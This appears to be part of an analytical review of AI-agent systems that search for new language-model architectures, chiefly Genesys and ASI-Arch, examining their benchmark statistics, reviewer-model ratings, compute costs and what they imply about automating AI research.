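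However, scores can vary for reasons unrelated to quality. Scores on small tests vary more by chance, which may be why WNLI looked informative. MRPC had the largest spread, from 31 to 69 percent, which are almost exactly the scores a model would get by always answering "no" and always answering "yes". The rules also removed HellaSwag and other common tests because the small models used in the search were guessing. A 350M model trained on 50 billion tokens might well do better than guessing, so these tests could have been useful in the final comparison.

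The nine-task average is a poor guide to fine differences between designs, as VQH shows. Each VQH block can carry information forward by at most three tokens, yet the model's average at 350M parameters is only 2.7 points below GPT's. VQH also has the best score of all ten models on BLiMP, where the sentences are short.

The error in predicting new text would be a better measure because it uses every token and can show much smaller differences between small models. The corpus includes 0.42 billion tokens for testing, but the paper does not compare the ten models by this measure.

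Cheng and colleagues also used different training code for the human and Genesys designs. They kept the settings from the search for the Genesys models. For the human designs, they used the official code, or a community version for RetNet, with settings published for models of the same size. This probably helps the human designs, because the published settings suit them better, but it could hurt them if those settings were meant for other data or longer training. The results therefore reflect both the blocks and their training methods, although the search was meant to isolate the effect of the block.

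### Are the designs competitive?

Cheng and colleagues argue that the best Genesys designs are competitive with human designs. No model scores best on every task, which they note is common in work on small language models, and the Genesys designs stay close to strong human ones across the tasks. They conclude that language models can automate "human-level LM research, at least at the functional level". They call the best designs "highly competitive" in the paper's abstract, but only "competitive" in the version on the proceedings page.

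The milder word is fair for Geogate and HMamba. The results don't show that either is clearly worse than the human designs at these sizes, and writing new blocks that train stably on 50 billion tokens is an achievement for agents. But each ties with a design it closely resembles, GPT for Geogate and Mamba2 for HMamba. A change that had no effect on performance would also produce a tie, so the results show that the agents can modify a good block without breaking it. Showing that they can improve one would require a lead larger than the noise, preferably over several training runs.

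NeurIPS accepted the paper for its main track, but the conference page has only the abstract, not the reviews. No other group appears to have retrained the five designs and published the results. The code and design records are public, and training a 125M model takes little compute by current standards, so an outside group could train Geogate and GPT several times each with the same program and compare their errors on new text.

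## What Genesys shows about automating AI research

Genesys trained about a thousand designs to find its five finalists, and the agents made only some of the decisions in that process. How much of the research Genesys automated depends on which decisions the agents made and how well they made them.

### The division of labour

The agents searched the literature, proposed changes, reviewed the proposals, wrote the code and repaired it when tests failed. Cheng and colleagues had already made most of the other decisions. They set the goal and the fitness measure, and chose the seeds, the library, the code template, the validity tests, the training text, the benchmarks and the number of runs at each size. They also wrote the rules for choosing parents and promoting designs to larger sizes. The processes that apply the promotion rules are ordinary programs that don't use a language model, though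 the paper calls them "verifier agents".

After the search, people picked the tasks for the final comparison, trained the human designs and interpreted the results.

A human research group makes many of these decisions during the research. If every model scored at chance on HellaSwag, for example, the group would probably replace that benchmark or train for longer. The Genesys agents could do neither, so the verifiers kept running a test that provided almost no information.

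### How well the agents judged ideas

The reviewers rated proposals before any code existed, so their ratings are the most direct evidence of how well the agents could predict a design's fitness. The correlation between rating and fitness was only about 0.04 in size, which means that ratings account for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in fitness. The paper gives the correlation as negative in the text and positive in the figure caption, but the sign hardly matters when the correlation is this small.

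The amount spent on a design also had a correlation of only 0.04 with its fitness. Later designs tended to be slightly fitter, with a correlation of 0.14, although the measure is called fitness in the text and ratings in the plot's caption. With about a thousand designs, chance alone often produces correlations of around 0.03, so the small improvement over time is probably real, while the other two correlations could be zero.

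The ratings also depended on which model the system happened to draw as the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Chance of selection | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 4.22 | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 4.23 | 0.11 |
| o1-preview | 25% | 3.64 | 0.72 |
| o1-mini | 25% | 3.78 | 0.72 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a rating below 3, and GPT-4o used only five different values. Their average ratings were both almost two standard deviations above the pass mark of 4, so a proposal reviewed by either model was very likely to pass. The odds were much closer to even with o1-preview, whose median rating was exactly 4.

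Cheng and colleagues reply that the correlation leaves out the proposals that the reviewers rejected, which might have produced worse designs. This is a fair point, since height matters a lot for who becomes a professional basketball player even though it is a poor guide to which professionals score most. They add that the reviewers screen for novelty, which fitness doesn't measure. Training a random sample of rejected proposals would show whether the reviewers had kept out bad ideas, but the paper doesn't include this experiment.

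Even if the reviewers did remove the worst proposals, their ratings were almost useless for ranking the rest, and it took training runs to do that. Without test results to guide the choice of parents, the search gained much less. In the full search, a few successful designs became the parents of a great many others, and the number of links per design had a standard deviation of 10.9, compared with 1.8 in the version without test results.

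The agents' proposals were still better than random mutations, most of which produce useless programs. In the main run, 84 percent of design sessions ended in a trained model. The agents could suggest changes that worked, but they could not predict which would work best.

The search also favoured ideas close to existing designs. Proposals from GPT-4o led to slightly fitter designs than most, but Cheng and colleagues noticed that some were simple variants of the transformer. They therefore recommend a mix of models, and they advise anyone using such a system in practice to have a person check the proposals.

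### Cheap ideas and costly experiments

The designs cost an average of $28.63 each in model fees, with a median of $16.90. All 1,162 designs together cost roughly $33,000. The system ran on ten machines with 70 graphics processors, 64 of them for training.

The training runs up to 125M parameters would take about 3,300 processor-hours if every block were as fast as GPT. At an assumed rental price of one dollar an hour, they would cost about $3,300, a tenth of the model fees. The agents would still have cost more than the search experiments if the new blocks had taken three times as long to train.

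This balance depends on the models being tiny. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a 350M model trained on 50 billion tokens needs about 1,800 times as much as a 14M model trained on 0.7 billion. Training the five finalists at 350M took more computation than the planned budget for all 1,590 smaller runs. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about the same computation as 1.4 million of the smallest runs.

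These figures are relevant to a debate about how much AI can speed up its own development. Optimists expect rapid progress once agents can produce almost unlimited ideas and code. Sceptics reply that someone still has to test the ideas, and that the computing power available for experiments grows much more slowly.

A simple formula captures the sceptics' argument. Suppose that ideas and code take up a fraction $f$ of a project's time and experiments take up the rest. If agents do the first part $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

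$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With $f = 0.5$ and $s = 10$, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. The speedup cannot exceed 2, however fast the agents become.

Optimists can reply that $f$ isn't fixed, because researchers with better ideas need fewer experiments and a more efficient architecture lets later experiments use less compute. The main question is then whether agents can tell which experiments are worth running.

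The Genesys ratings allow a rough estimate of the gain from selecting proposals by rating. Suppose agents write ten proposals for every training run, and the verifiers train only the one with the highest rating. Fitness had a nearly normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain over a random choice is therefore $1.54 \times 4 \times r$ points, where $r$ is the correlation between rating and fitness. This is about a quarter of a point if $r = 0.04$, but 3.1 points if $r = 0.5$, which is close to the 4.2 points that the full search gained over a thousand designs.

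So in Genesys, extra ideas without extra training runs would have achieved very little, as the sceptics would predict. But the reviewers were all models from 2024. The estimate shows how much Genesys would gain from better judgment, which newer models may well have.

### ASI-Arch

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar search called ASI-Arch. The first version came out a month after the Genesys paper, with the bolder title "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery".

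ASI-Arch starts from a single human design, DeltaNet, a linear attention model. DeltaNet stores earlier text in a state of fixed size, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. One agent both proposes a change and writes the code, which is meant to prevent the kind of mismatch that spoiled VQH. Another agent writes up the lessons of each experiment for later rounds. The fitness score gives equal weight to training error, benchmark results and a language model's opinion of the design. That opinion therefore directly affects the ranking, whereas the Genesys reviewer only decided whether a proposal could go ahead.

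The system ran 1,773 experiments with 20M-parameter models, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340M parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five designs at 1.3B parameters on 15B tokens. The whole project took about 20,000 processor-hours.

The table gives the results at the largest size. Accuracy is the average over 14 benchmarks. Perplexity measures the error in predicting text, here from Wikipedia, and lower is better.

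| Design | Origin | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet | ASI-Arch | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | ASI-Arch | 51.79 | 16.65 |
| ContentSharpRouter | ASI-Arch | 51.61 | 16.05 |
| PathGateFusionNet | ASI-Arch | 51.48 | 16.18 |
| Mamba2 | human | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | ASI-Arch | 51.11 | 16.26 |
| DeltaNet | human | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | human | 50.46 | 16.84 |

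Xu and colleagues emphasize that their best design improves on DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. Based on the number of questions in each benchmark, the standard error of the difference between two models' average scores is up to about 0.6 points. Mamba2's true gain could easily be zero, so the ratio means little. The 0.97 gain is also the largest of five designs, which on average beat DeltaNet by 0.56 points.

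The perplexity scores are better evidence. All five designs have lower perplexity than the three human ones, though HierGateNet's margin is only 0.01. The best design's perplexity is 5 percent lower than Mamba2's. There are no repeated training runs at this size, but the results are still more convincing than the Genesys finalists' tie with GPT and Mamba2.

However, the five designs train 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and use 42 to 99 percent more memory. DeltaNet could process 18 to 22 billion tokens in the time one of them takes to process its 15 billion, so their advantage might be smaller in a comparison at equal training time.

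On the seven benchmarks used in both of the larger tests, FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over DeltaNet also narrowed, from 2.9 points at 340 million parameters to 1.4 points at 1.3 billion. The larger models were also trained for longer.

In ASI-Arch, the number of successful designs rose almost in a straight line with the number of experiments, and Xu and colleagues conclude that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. But the standard for success stayed the same, so if a constant share of designs met it, the count would rise in a straight line even after the search had stopped improving. They also found that the 50 best designs kept getting better, which is stronger evidence of progress, although the best 50 of any growing collection will tend to improve.

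Most of the ideas in Genesys's designs came from people. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the components of every design, and it attributed 51.7 percent to the literature, 38.2 percent to lessons from earlier experiments and 10.1 percent to original thinking. Among the 105 best designs, it attributed only 6.6 percent to original thinking. These designs mostly relied on gates and convolutions, which are well tested. Xu and colleagues consider relying on tested components sensible in such a specialized field. They are probably right, but it also suggests that the search succeeded by recombining known ideas.

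Agents can take over one of the tasks that people performed in Genesys, which is curating the library. GPT-5.5 assembled a replacement library, and a short search with it reached a best score of 2.55. Two searches with the human-curated library reached 2.52 and 2.43. This suggests that the replacement is at least as good, though three runs are limited evidence.

### AIRA

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem between two systems. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents have 24 hours to arrange basic components into new architectures. The agents test candidates with millions of parameters, and the researchers scale the best ones up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. In AIRA-Design, 20 agents write new attention mechanisms and training programs themselves.

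AIRA-Compose produced 14 architectures, some transformers and some mixtures of transformer and Mamba layers. At 1 billion parameters, the transformer AIRAformer-D improved on the accuracy of Llama 3.2 by 2.4 percent, and the mixed design AIRAhybrid-D improved on it by 3.8 percent. Llama 3.2 is a fairly recent production model, so it is a more demanding baseline than DeltaNet. The gains are also far larger than Geogate's lead of 0.03 points over GPT. Some of the advantage may be luck, since a few of any 14 designs will score above their true level.

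AIRA-Design had more freedom but was less successful with new mechanisms. On two tasks from Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long inputs, its designs came within 2.3 and 2.6 percent of matching the best human results. The agents did better at improving training programs under a fixed time limit, where an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 beat the best published result.

AIRA-Compose is closer to classical architecture search than Genesys is, because its agents arrange existing components. The contrast between the two AIRA systems therefore fits the results of ASI-Arch, where agents also did best with components people had already invented.

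### Newer agents and wider research

A more recent search needed far fewer trials. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), agents evaluated 63 candidates before the researchers picked a winner, Context-First DeltaNet. Its human-designed parent has a matrix as its memory, and the new design adds a vector as a second memory. For each token, it updates the vector first, then uses the matrix to correct the remaining error. When the researchers trained it and three human designs, including its parent, at about 1.3 billion parameters, it kept its advantage. The 63 trials may have been enough because the agents had better judgment or because they had a stronger starting point.

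Agents have also moved into areas that Genesys kept fixed. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) uses an evolutionary loop to design training algorithms and ways of preparing training data, as well as architectures. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), agents pursue nine efficiency goals while keeping the language model's quality above a set level. Genesys did not reward efficiency. *Auto-Research Arena* reports that ideas from one goal could give the search for another a better starting point, but it warns against reading much into small differences in speed because the measurements are noisy.

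Much of this progress is in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier to apply. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. In a system like Genesys, newer models should therefore be much better at writing valid blocks. It is less clear how much better they are at predicting which block will perform best, since checking each prediction requires a training run.

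Where experiments aren't needed, people can become the bottleneck instead. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), researchers gave agents problems in optimization theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas, and the researchers estimate a full review would take them months. They conclude that agents can now handle much of the routine work in theoretical research, at least in the fields they tried.

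In the broadest test, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues ran the experiment, and *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the results. Most studies were about language models with at most 14 billion parameters. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

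The agents were good at checking one another's work when they could run the code, but reviewers that only read the text were much less reliable. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. In another test, an editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. About half of the criticisms that reviewers had called major, and a fifth of those they had called minor, overturned the study's main conclusion. The Genesys reviewer was like the text-only reviewers, because it rated ideas that no one had yet run.

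Maier also reports that agents converged on an early leader when they could see one another's scores. The Genesys search similarly concentrated on a few parent designs, though its selection rules caused this.

Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers on continual learning, which studies how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones. They found a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting in 20 percent of the agent studies, compared with 90 percent of the human papers. A proposed solution beat the strongest baseline in 11 percent of the agent studies and 76 percent of the human papers.

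This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for novelty and positive results, while the agent studies had passed no such filter. When Ahmad and colleagues compared agent studies with ordinary human preprints, the preprints scored only 0.39 points higher on novelty, on a ten-point scale, and the agent studies scored about 2 points higher on rigour. However, two Gemini models gave those ratings, and *When AI Designs AI* (2026) cautions that language models can be biased and inconsistent judges of novelty.
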